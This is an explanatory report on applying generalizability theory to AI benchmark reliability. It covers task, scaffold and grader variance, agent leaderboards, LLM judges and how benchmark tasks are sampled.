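Expected mean squares work best on complete tables. If some results are missing, an evaluator can fit a mixed model, which finds the variances that would make the observed results most probable. A Bayesian version starts with a prior distribution for each variance and gives a range of plausible values instead of a single estimate. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used the Bayesian approach on leaderboards where many combinations of model and test condition were missing. It analysed the log-odds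 of success instead of the percentage, because normal approximations are misleading when models solve almost everything or almost nothing. Variance components on the log-odds scale aren't comparable with those in this example.

A Bayesian analysis will return an estimate even when the data can't determine one. If one group of models attempted only tasks from one source, and a second group attempted only tasks from a different source, the results can't show whether the groups differ in ability or the tasks differ in difficulty. Any estimate that separates the two comes from the prior.

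### Why rankings need less than absolute scores

How much error a score contains depends on whether it is used to rank models or to estimate the share of the task universe that a model can solve. Task difficulty adds error only to the estimate. If a benchmark happens to include too many hard tasks, every model's score drops by about the same amount, so the estimates are too low but the ranking stays the same. The model-by-task component adds error to the ranking as well, because a different draw of tasks would favour different models.

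For a test with n tasks and k runs per task, the *relative error variance*, which applies to rankings, is

σ²(model × task)/n + σ²(run)/(nk)

and the *absolute error variance*, which applies to the score itself, is

σ²(task)/n + σ²(model × task)/n + σ²(run)/(nk)

Each error variance has a matching coefficient between 0 and 1. The *generalizability coefficient* Eρ² is for rankings, and the *dependability coefficient* Φ is for scores that someone interprets on their own:

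Eρ² = σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + relative error variance)

Φ = σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + absolute error variance)

Eρ² and Φ both give the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. Eρ² is also the squared correlation between models' scores on the test and their average scores over the universe. Φ can't exceed Eρ², because absolute error includes all of relative error plus task difficulty.

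The square root of the absolute error variance is the absolute standard error, the typical distance between a model's score and its generalized accuracy. With one run per task, the simple formula √(s(1 − s)/n) estimates this standard error for an average model. The relative error explains why Miller advises comparing two models task by task. With 50 tasks and one run, the difference between two models has a standard error of 6.9 points when both models are tested on the same tasks. Treating their scores as coming from separate sets of tasks would give 9.2 points.

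Task difficulty cancels out only if the models attempt the same tasks. If each model got its own random set of 50, one could draw harder tasks than another, and the error in the ranking would be as large as the absolute error.

### More runs or more tasks?

A *D-study*, or decision study, uses the components from a G-study in these formulas to predict how other designs would perform. With 50 tasks and one run, the relative error variance in the example is 0.050/50 + 0.070/50 = 0.0024. Task difficulty adds 0.090/50 = 0.0018, for an absolute error variance of 0.0042. The table compares this design with two ways of extending it.

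| Design | Attempts per model | Eρ² | Φ | Absolute standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one run | 50 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.065 |
| 50 tasks, eight runs | 400 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.055 |
| 200 tasks, one run | 200 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.032 |

Eight runs per task improve the ranking noticeably but reduce the standard error by only one point. Even unlimited runs would leave it at 5.3 points, because repeated runs don't change which 50 tasks are in the test. Using 200 tasks halves the standard error and takes half as many attempts as the eight-run design. But someone has to write and check the extra 150 tasks, which may cost far more than computing time.

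The coefficients also depend on which models take the test. Suppose the models were more alike, with a model component of 0.0025, and the other components stayed the same. With 50 tasks and one run, the standard error would still be 6.5 points, but Eρ² would drop from 0.81 to 0.51 because the models would be harder to tell apart. In *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (2000), the psychometrician Robert Brennan notes that an investigator who mainly wants accurate individual scores may care more about the standard error than about either coefficient. This applies to an evaluator who wants to know whether a particular model is below a safety threshold.

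A coefficient also averages over models of different ability. The Stanford AIMS Lab warns that if the strongest models solve nearly all of a benchmark's tasks, the benchmark can look reliable overall and still be useless for comparing those models.

D-study predictions depend on the estimated variance components, which are often imprecise when the G-study covers few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated a generalizability coefficient from five models, four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools and turns its output into actions). The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, so the ranking could be anywhere from completely unreliable to quite reliable.

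### Fixed and random, crossed and nested

So far the example has treated tasks as a *random* facet, meaning that the 50 tasks represent a larger universe of tasks. An evaluator interested only in these 50 tasks treats the facet as *fixed*. A model's special aptitude for some of the tasks is then part of what the test measures, and only the run component counts as error. The variance of the models' expected scores rises from 0.010 to 0.010 + 0.050/50 = 0.011, and the error variance falls to 0.070/50 = 0.0014.

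This raises Eρ² from 0.81 to 0.89 and lowers the standard error from 6.5 to 3.7 points with no extra attempts. The improvement comes entirely from narrowing the claim, since the evaluator can no longer draw conclusions about tasks outside the 50. In NIST's terms, the score now estimates benchmark accuracy instead of generalized accuracy.

Researchers can easily treat tasks as fixed without noticing. A team might run the same benchmark twice, find that the two sets of scores correlate at 0.89, and conclude that the benchmark ranks models reliably. If the second run used 50 new tasks, the expected correlation would be only 0.81. Brennan points out that educational researchers make the same mistake when they have two raters mark the same task and report the raters' agreement as the reliability of the test.

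Deciding what to measure also determines what counts as error. As Hardy, Azam and colleagues explain, if a model works unusually well with one scaffold, that is useful information for a buyer who will deploy the two together, but a source of error for someone who wants to rank the models themselves.

One facet is *nested* in another when each of its conditions occurs with only one condition of the other. Questions about a passage are nested in that passage. Runs in the example are nested in pairs of model and task, because one model's first run has no special connection with another model's first run. The score therefore has a single run effect, with no separate interactions between run and task or between run and model.

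Brennan's teaching module *Generalizability Theory* (1992) shows how much these choices can matter. In its invented example, students write essays on three prompts, and two raters mark each essay. If the same two raters mark everything, Eρ² is 0.74. Treating the prompts as fixed raises it to 0.88. If a different pair of raters marks the essays for each prompt, so that raters are nested in prompts, Eρ² is 0.76. This is slightly higher than 0.74 because six raters average out their individual preferences for particular students better than two do.

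The module also shows why a single error term isn't enough. The classical Spearman–Brown formula predicts that doubling the number of prompts would raise reliability from 0.74 to 0.85. The correct figure is 0.82, because the same two raters still mark everything, and more prompts don't reduce the effect of their preferences. Brennan recommends a crossed G-study with many conditions of each facet, because its components can predict the reliability of both crossed and nested designs. A nested G-study merges some of the components needed to predict the reliability of a crossed design.

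### Tasks that come in families

The error formulas assume that tasks are independent draws from the universe. This assumption fails when tasks come in families, such as DROP's questions about the same passage or several bugs in one program. Another task from the same family adds less information than a task from a new family.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured this loss with the *design effect*:

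1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is the factor by which correlation within task families increases the variance of the average score. Here m is the number of tasks in each family, and ρ is the correlation between a model's scores on two tasks from the same family. The sum of m independent scores has m times the variance of one score. If the scores are correlated, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds ρ times the variance of one score, so the variance of the sum is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Grouping tasks into families therefore has no effect on the variance when ρ is 0, while a whole family gives only as much information as one task when ρ is 1.

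Suppose the 200 tasks in the worked example came in 40 families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between tasks in the same family. The design effect is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 200 tasks give about as much precision as 67 independent ones. The absolute standard error rises from 3.2 to 5.6 points, which is closer to the 6.5 points of the 50-task test.

Real families differ in size and in how closely their tasks are related, so Miller's 2024 paper recommends *clustered standard errors*, which don't require a single value of ρ. For each pair of tasks in the same family, the evaluator multiplies the deviations of their scores from the overall average. The product is positive if the model solved both tasks or failed both. The evaluator then sums these products over all families, doubles the sum, divides it by n², and adds the result to the square of the ordinary standard error to get the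 square of the clustered one.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Families | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

MGSM consists of school mathematics problems, each translated into several languages, and a model that can solve a problem in one language can often solve it in another. The correction for related questions is small on RACE-H, a reading exam with only three or four questions per passage. On DROP, the design effect is about nine, so its 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

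A mixed model can handle families by treating them as another random facet, with tasks nested inside them. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* shows that this gives the same correction as Miller's formula if tasks are equally correlated in every family. The mixed model must still include an effect for each task. In the paper's comparison of six models on 1,497 questions, the standard error of the difference between two models was 1.57 points with effects only for subject area. Adding an effect for each question reduced it to 1.30 by removing the difficulty that the models had in common.

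Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few task families. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, cites a standard minimum of about 50. An evaluator with 500 tasks from ten programs has only ten families, which is too few to trust the clustered standard errors, and adding more tasks from the same programs would not fix this.

### Tasks and raters in school science

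Around 1990, many American educators wanted to replace multiple-choice exams with *performance assessments*, in which students carry out experiments or solve open-ended problems. The main worry was that raters would disagree about how to score the work. Shavelson, Baxter and Gao (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, used generalizability theory to find out where the error in the scores came from. A longer technical report by Shavelson, Gao and Baxter adds data from two military jobs.

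In one of the datasets, from California, 120 students worked through five science stations of about 15 minutes each. At one station, they tested samples of lake water to find out why fish were dying. Three raters scored every answer from 0 to 4. In all five datasets, differences between raters contributed almost nothing to the variance, and the largest source of error was the person-by-task component, which corresponds to the model-by-task component in benchmarks. Students who did well at one station often did badly at another.

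| Test | Person-by-task share of variance | Eρ² with one task | Tasks needed for Eρ² of about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science experiments | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| Mathematics | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy engine room | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine Corps rifleman | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

Brennan reanalysed the California data as a D-study. The variance components were 0.298 for person, 0.493 for person-by-task and 0.003 for rater. Five tasks with three raters give a generalizability coefficient (Eρ²) of 0.73, and even an unlimited number of raters would raise it only to 0.75. Ten tasks with one rater give 0.82, even though this design needs only ten ratings per student instead of fifteen.

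Defenders of performance assessments objected that the tasks weren't similar enough. Shavelson and colleagues replied that person-by-task variance was still the main source of error when the tasks were very similar, as in an experiment where students connected circuits to six closed boxes to work out which held a battery, a bulb, a wire or nothing. Making the tasks more alike would also have made them less representative of science as a whole.

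Cronbach and three co-authors raised a more serious difficulty in 1997. Students usually attempt each task only once, so a poor result may reflect the day rather than the task. Shavelson and colleagues took up this problem in a follow-up paper, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*. In the original data, 26 students had repeated two experiments after five months. The person-by-task component accounted for 32% of the variance. The interaction of person, task and occasion, in which a student might do better at one experiment in May and at the other in October, accounted for 59%.

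Twenty-six students and two tasks provide only weak evidence, but Brennan reports a similar pattern in several studies. Using more tasks is still good advice, because each new task also gives the student a fresh attempt, so error from both tasks and attempts averages out. But the pattern does mean that repeating the same tasks on other days could help more than the original analysis suggested. Evaluators of AI models can separate the two sources of error more easily, since a model can attempt a task many times without remembering earlier attempts.

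The effect of raters isn't always small. Brennan attributes the small effect to careful training and detailed scoring rules, and cites studies from 1912 and 1913 in which teachers gave widely different grades to the same English and geometry papers. An AI evaluation that uses human or automated graders therefore needs its own estimate of the rater component.

### Bias that every task shares

Generalizability theory analyses variation, so it can't detect an error that is the same for every task in the pool. The Stanford AIMS Lab compares this to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Its readings agree with one another, so repeating the measurement doesn't reveal the fault.

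Suppose every task in the 200-task benchmark includes the name of the file that contains the bug, and this raises each model's success rate 15 points above its rate on real work. A G-study would include the 15 points in the grand mean. The absolute standard error would still be about 3 points, although the scores would be 15 points too high for real work. If the hint helped some models more than others, the G-study would count the extra variation as lasting differences between the models, and Eρ² could even rise.

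The school science data show how large such an effect can be. Shavelson and colleagues gave 186 students two experiments in each of four formats. The average score out of 6 was 3.90 on computer simulations, 3.35 when an expert watched the students work, 3.21 when raters marked their notebooks, and 1.85 on short written questions. If the students had answered only the written questions, they would have seemed about half as capable as they did on the simulations, and no variance component would have shown the difference. The researchers could measure the effect of format only because the same students did the same experiments in all four.

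## How much do AI scores depend on the tasks chosen, and when do more tasks stop helping?

According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on tests of how well people work with AI, generalizability theory's most important result for performance tests came from school science experiments, which showed that a person's score depends heavily on which tasks the test includes. An AI model can attempt hundreds of tasks, which averages out most of the error from the choice of tasks. But more tasks don't average out error from conditions that stay the same throughout the test, such as the scaffold or the grader.

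Much of the evidence concerns AI agents, which are models that use a scaffold to carry out multi-step tasks. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy and colleagues analysed 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks. Of these runs, 29,923 come from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which researchers at Princeton University maintain. Its 1,117 tasks include fixing bugs, searching the web and serving airline customers. It covers 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model. The other 13 benchmarks come from the Harbor Index, a small collection of hard tasks that Hardy and colleagues used as a check.

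### Why small interactions matter

The table shows how Hardy and colleagues divided the variance in single attempts on the Princeton leaderboard. The last column assumes that every model attempts the same tasks on one benchmark with one scaffold.

| Source of variance | Share | Do more tasks reduce its effect on the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 29.9% | It has no effect |
| Task | 29.7% | It has no effect |
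| Scaffold, and its interactions with benchmark and task | 12.6% | It has no effect |
| Model | 3.2% | This is what the ranking should reflect |
| Model × task | 4.0% | Yes |
| Remainder, including run-to-run variation | 16.8% | Yes |
| Model × benchmark | 1.5% | No |
| Model × scaffold | 0.8% | No |
| Model × benchmark × scaffold | 1.6% | No |

These benchmarks can tell models apart even though models account for only about 3% of the variance, because that share describes single attempts and leaderboard scores are averages. Suppose that lasting differences between models make up 3% of the variance, and that the model-by-task interaction and the remainder together make up 50%. The reliability of the ranking, Eρ², is then 3/(3 + 50) ≈ 0.06 with one task and 3/(3 + 50/100) ≈ 0.86 with 100 tasks.

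That calculation leaves out the last three rows of the table, which add up to 3.9% of the variance and don't shrink when tasks are added to the same benchmark under the same scaffold. For 100 tasks, the shares in the table give Eρ² = 3.2/(3.2 + 3.9 + 20.8/100) ≈ 0.44, and an unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.45. The three interactions in those rows therefore cut the ranking's reliability by half, while differences in task difficulty, which make up 30% of the variance, don't affect the ranking.

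### Rankings of models and rankings of systems

For a single benchmark with n tasks and a scaffolds, Hardy and colleagues calculate the reliability of a ranking of models as

Eρ² = σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(model × task)/n + σ²(model × scaffold)/a + σ²(rest)/(na))

As n grows, the two terms that contain it shrink towards zero. The formula then approaches a ceiling:

σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(model × scaffold)/a)

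The only way to raise this ceiling is to test the models with more scaffolds.

An evaluator can instead rank pairs of model and scaffold, or systems, so that differences between scaffolds no longer count as error.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Eρ² for systems | Eρ² for models | Ceiling for models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
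| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

All nine benchmarks rank systems reliably, but only two rank models with a reliability above 0.8. The number of tasks explains little of the difference in reliability between benchmarks. CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published papers, has 45 tasks and the highest reliability for models. Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, has 300 tasks and the lowest.

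More tasks would help most on τ-bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark, but even an unlimited number would add only 0.097 there. A ceiling of 0.669 with three scaffolds implies that the model-by-scaffold variance is about 1.5 times the model variance. If that estimate is right, testing with six scaffolds would raise the ceiling to about 0.80.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two scaffolds' results for the models would agree on the same tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, although the 95% interval for the second figure runs from almost 0 to 0.58. A scaffold can also change which tasks get solved without raising the overall score. They estimated an 84% probability that, apart from average differences, success on particular tasks depends more on the scaffold than on the model. A developer choosing a scaffold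 for one job may therefore learn little from its average score.

### More tasks or more benchmarks?

An evaluator who wants to know which model is the best agent in general can spread the tasks over several benchmarks. For b benchmarks, a scaffolds and N tasks in total, the relative error variance is

σ²(model × benchmark)/b + σ²(model × scaffold)/a + σ²(model × benchmark × scaffold)/(ab) + σ²(model × task)/N + σ²(rest)/(aN)

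For a fixed N, using more benchmarks reduces the first and third terms and leaves the others unchanged. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise Eρ² from about 0.44 to 0.75. The variance shares from the first table give similar results, and they also make it possible to compare other designs:

| Design | Attempts per model | Eρ² |
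|---|---|---|
| One benchmark, 270 tasks, one scaffold | 270 | 0.45 |
| One benchmark, 2,700 tasks, one scaffold | 2,700 | 0.45 |
| Nine benchmarks, 30 tasks each, one scaffold | 270 | 0.72 |
| Nine benchmarks, 10 tasks each, three scaffolds | 270 | 0.84 |

Ten times as many tasks on one benchmark make no visible difference, while the last design greatly improves the ranking without extra attempts. The 0.84 figure is rough because the data give only imprecise estimates of the scaffold interactions. The calculation also leaves out the work of getting three scaffolds to run on nine benchmarks.

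How much adding a benchmark improves reliability depends on the benchmark, and a noisy one adds less than one that separates the models well. When Hardy and colleagues repeated the analysis, leaving out one benchmark at a time, reliability fell most without CORE-Bench Hard. Much of that benchmark's contribution came from a single scaffold that separated the models unusually well.

Evaluators who use several benchmarks often need far fewer tasks from each. Running nine benchmarks in full costs more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and still give a projected Eρ² of 0.71. To check such projections, Hardy and colleagues drew 500 random subsets of the tasks and compared the resulting rankings with the full one. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the average rank correlation was 0.93, and the same model came first in 83% of the subsets. With 30 tasks, these figures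 rose to 0.98 and 99%. The subsets used the same benchmarks and scaffolds as the full ranking, so this check shows only that the extra tasks added little, not that the ranking would hold with other scaffolds.

Evidence from outside the leaderboard is more limited. Hardy and colleagues checked how well two rankings of the models agreed with results on four other agent benchmarks. One ranking used plain average scores, and the other used the model effects from their analysis, which adjust for tasks, benchmarks and scaffolds. On a measure of agreement that runs from −1 to 1, the adjusted ranking averaged 0.79 and the plain one 0.46. The adjusted ranking agreed better with all four benchmarks. However, three of the comparisons covered only six or seven models, and none of the four differences was clearly distinguishable from chance.

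Combining benchmarks also changes what the scores measure. Adding customer-service tasks would not help someone who wants to know which model repairs software best. If an evaluator cares only about the kind of work in one benchmark and treats that benchmark as fixed, Eρ² for the first design in the table rises from 0.45 to 0.65.

Breadth seems important for safety benchmarks too, although the evidence is weak. *Safety Under Scaffolding* attributed about 59% of the variance to the model-by-benchmark interaction. Its reliability estimate was 0.25, which was very imprecise, and the projected reliability with eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks was only 0.51. One of its four benchmarks tested sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If a model can do well on that benchmark and badly on the others, safety may not be a single quality on which models can be ranked.

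Low reliability also affects benchmarks that don't test agents. *Are Tabular Foundation Model Rankings Reliable?* examines models that make predictions from tables of data, using 14 datasets, 48 tasks and up to 35 models. Only two of the datasets produced rankings with an Eρ² above 0.80. The 14 datasets average three or four tasks each, so more tasks might well help here.

### When an AI model does the grading

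Many tasks, such as writing an essay or giving advice, have no answer key. Developers often use another language model, called an LLM judge, to grade the answers. If one grader marks everything, its bias toward particular systems affects the scores on every task, which limits reliability just as using a single scaffold does.

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured this limit with about 350,000 grades. Nine AI graders scored answers from 42 systems, made up of 14 models with three prompt configurations each, on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from three public benchmarks and from a set that Anand had selected because systems' scores on them differed widely. With a single grader and unlimited questions, Eρ² approaches

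σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system × grader))

The result depends on which graders an evaluator would accept. Anand's main analysis uses six current models as graders. The analysis with all nine graders adds an outdated model, a deliberately weak one and a second copy of one of the six.

| Questions | Ceiling, six graders | Graders needed | Ceiling, nine graders | Graders needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
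| Anand's selected set | 0.929 | 1 | 0.746 | 2 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 1 | 0.792 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 3 | 0.706 | 7 |
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 5 | 0.600 | 25 |

The "Graders needed" columns give the number of graders that would bring Eρ² to 0.80 with 30 questions and three grading runs. On MT-Bench, one current grader can't reach 0.80 with any number of questions, but five are enough with 30. As with agents, ranking the underlying models is harder. When Anand treated the three prompt configurations as variation within a model, the ceiling for MT-Bench with all nine graders dropped from 0.600 to 0.404.

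Anand prefers to report the *minimum detectable difference*, the smallest gap between two systems' scores that would be statistically significant:

1.96 × √(2 × relative error variance)

The formula includes a 2 because both scores contain error. This measure doesn't depend on how much the systems in the study differ, so it can be estimated more precisely than Eρ². With 30 questions and one grader, it ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points on the five-point scale. A true difference equal to this measure would reach significance only about half the time.

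Anand then collected 60 improvements that other researchers had reported on scales that could be converted to five points. The median was 0.28 points. Seventeen were on MT-Bench, and all were smaller than 0.54 points, the minimum detectable difference for its full 80 questions. The improvements could still be real, since the 0.54 figure comes from the panel of nine, including the weak grader, and from a general-purpose scoring guide instead of MT-Bench's own. But a reader can't tell from one grader's scores whether an improvement of 0.2 points would still appear with a different grader.

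Better grading instructions can raise the ceiling as much as adding graders. When Anand switched to MT-Bench's grading instructions, with their ten-point scale and reference answers, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on the same systems, questions and graders. Asking graders which of two answers was better raised it to 0.986, although this experiment covered only 11 systems. But pairwise grading introduced a new bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so graders have to judge each pair in both orders.

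*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) compared variation between tasks with variation between graders. Five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench ten times each, and the same five models graded all the answers. For GPT-5.2's answers, the variance was 0.634 between questions and 0.339 between graders. Averaging over 80 questions marked by one grader reduces the question variance to 0.634/80 ≈ 0.008 but leaves the grader variance at 0.339. For every model, the choice of grader accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the average score.

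A grader that is equally strict with every model doesn't affect the ranking, but graders also favour different models. Qwen 2.5 7B, the weakest of the five according to the whole panel, gave its own answers the joint highest score.

Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the graders through the questions, so that each grades an equal share and their average differences cancel out. With five grading calls per question, a single grader ranked a different model first than the full panel did in 51% of simulated tests. Rotating the graders reduced this to 20% with the same number of calls. Rotation can't remove a bias that all five graders share, because the panel's average is the standard of comparison.

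### Where the error comes from on different benchmarks

The best way to make a score more precise can differ between benchmarks. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed the knowledge test MMLU and AILuminate, which tests whether models respond safely to hazardous requests. For AILuminate, three AI graders judged 141 responses from four models. The choice of grader accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score. Disagreement between graders about particular responses added 17%, and differences in how the grading prompt's wording affected each grader added 12%. On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no grader, about 80% of the variance came from the choice of questions.

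So an evaluator with money to spare would do better to add graders to AILuminate and questions to MMLU. On AILuminate, using three graders and three wordings of the prompt instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Adding two more wordings and repeating everything eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. On MMLU, asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spending the same number of calls on new questions first and new wordings later.

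Collecting more data can also make error bars misleading. Messing used AI graders to pick the winners of 4,676 chatbot contests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. The goal was to estimate the average result across three graders and five prompt wordings. With one grader and one wording, 95% confidence intervals from samples of 100 contests contained that average reasonably often, but those from samples of 2,000 contained it only 78% of the time. The larger samples narrowed the intervals around one grader's result, which differed from the average.

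The same problem arises with scaffolds in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line. Its leaderboard calculates error bars only from repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. The published intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. Messing used 22,198 runs with six scaffolds to calculate intervals that also allowed for differences between tasks and between scaffolds, and these separated none of the pairs.

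Messing estimated that a model's score on Terminal-Bench typically moves 3.5 points up or down, relative to other models, when the scaffold changes. The difference between two models tested with one scaffold would therefore have a standard error of √2 × 3.5 ≈ 5 points even with unlimited tasks and runs. Their scores would have to differ by almost 10 points before an evaluator could be confident that the higher-scoring model would also be better on average across scaffolds.

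Some reliability figures for agents describe only how consistent repeated runs are. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the intraclass correlation, which separates differences between tasks from an agent's inconsistency on the same task. An agent that always solves the easy tasks and always fails the hard ones gets a high value, but every other agent might too, so the figure doesn't show which agent is better. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the same statistic to compare agent configurations on one task at a time. To combine tasks, it first subtracts each task's average, because differences in difficulty would otherwise count as differences between configurations and inflate the reliability.

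Technical faults can produce similar illusions. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeated grading calls at first returned a stored copy of the earlier grade. Anand would have concluded that the graders were perfectly consistent if the fault had gone unnoticed.

### How far the results carry over

Benchmarks rank models less reliably when the models perform similarly, as the strongest ones often do. In Anand's full set of systems, from 2024 to 2026, differences between systems made up 16.6% of the variance on the selected questions. Among ten leading models, the share was 1.9%. On Arena-Hard, it fell much less, from 19.2% to 15.7%. A benchmark that ranked last year's models reliably may not separate this year's best ones, so evaluators need to re-estimate its reliability as models change. In Hardy and colleagues' data, the results on several benchmarks are statistically compatible with no lasting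 differences between the models.

The scaffolds are an even narrower sample. Each benchmark on the Princeton leaderboard has only two or three, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on just one benchmark. Usually one scaffold is general-purpose and another is benchmark-specific. The large scaffold effects may partly reflect this difference, so results from two general-purpose scaffolds might agree more closely. The ceilings in the table are therefore much less certain than their three decimal places suggest. It is more certain that a ceiling exists, since the formula implies one whenever models respond differently to scaffolds.

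The estimated importance of tasks also depends on the statistical method. Hardy and colleagues' main method attributes between 2% and 12% of the variance within each benchmark to the model-by-task interaction. A second method, based on the distances between results, puts that share at 40% to 57%. It has no separate term for unexplained variation, so it counts some of that variation as interaction. Hardy and colleagues treat its figures as an upper bound.

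A highly reliable ranking can still be wrong, because AI graders can agree with one another while only partly capturing what human experts value. Anand tested this with SummEval, a collection of article summaries that experts had also graded. Going from 10 articles and one AI grader to 50 articles and nine graders raised Eρ² from 0.71 to 0.96. Agreement with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.60 to 0.71, and the AI graders were little better than chance at identifying the experts' top three systems.

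Scores can be unreliable even when the ranking is reliable. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute reliability, Φ, stayed near zero on several of the nine benchmarks even with more tasks, and concluded that the data can't support reliable absolute scores. This is partly because the models are so similar.

In the combined analysis of the nine benchmarks, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise a model's success rate on a typical task from 50% to about 69%. This estimate is very imprecise, and the true figure could be anywhere from 51% to 85%. A model that solves half its tasks with an average scaffold would be below a limit of 60%, but might exceed it with a better scaffold. Adding tasks while keeping the average scaffold would only measure the 50% more precisely.

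## How are benchmark tasks chosen in practice, and how large can the bias be?

The error formulas for tasks, runs and scaffolds assume that a benchmark's tasks are a random draw from their universe. Few benchmarks meet this assumption. Developers mostly pick tasks that are easy to find, that a program can score or that current models fail. These choices can shift a score by much more than its error bars suggest.

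### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers build benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini, a small language model, reduced them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then checked these by hand, kept 445, and recorded how each benchmark's developers had chosen and scored its tasks.

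The review distinguishes four ways of choosing tasks. *Convenience sampling* takes them from a readily available dataset. *Targeted sampling* defines a space of possible tasks and deliberately picks some of them, such as news stories from outlets that disagree. *Criterion sampling* applies fixed rules to a larger collection, and *random sampling* draws from a defined space by chance. Many benchmarks combine several methods.

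| Method | Used at all | Used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The 39.3% consists of the 12.3% that used only convenience sampling and the 27.0% that also used other methods. Targeted sampling has no known margin of error, as with the military job tests that experts put together, though it isn't necessarily worse than random sampling.

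Human exams and other existing sources supplied tasks for 38.2% of the benchmarks. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that students can handle on paper. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it would do with larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

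The review's percentages are approximate. Two experts independently reviewed 46 randomly chosen articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means the two experts gave the same answer about 76% of the time. The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review.

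### What is already public

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, report problems ("issues") and propose changes ("pull requests"). They collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, choosing popular ones because these tend to be better maintained and tested.

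They then kept only the accepted pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files, which left 11,407. Next, they installed each version of the software and ran its tests. They kept a task only if everything ran without errors and at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. The finished benchmark has 2,294 tasks.

| Project | Pull requests | Tasks | Share kept |
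|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 16,914 | 850 | 5.0% |
| SymPy | 11,928 | 386 | 3.2% |
| Matplotlib | 16,545 | 184 | 1.1% |
| Flask | 2,434 | 11 | 0.5% |
| All 12 projects | 93,139 | 2,294 | 2.5% |

A pull request to Django, a toolkit for building websites, was about eleven times as likely to become a task as one to Flask, a similar toolkit. Django supplies 37% of the tasks, so a model that is especially good at Django scores higher than it would if every pull request had been equally likely to be chosen. Django's large share results from how its programmers write tests and link their changes to issues, and from how easily old versions install, rather than from anyone's decision about how much Django should count.

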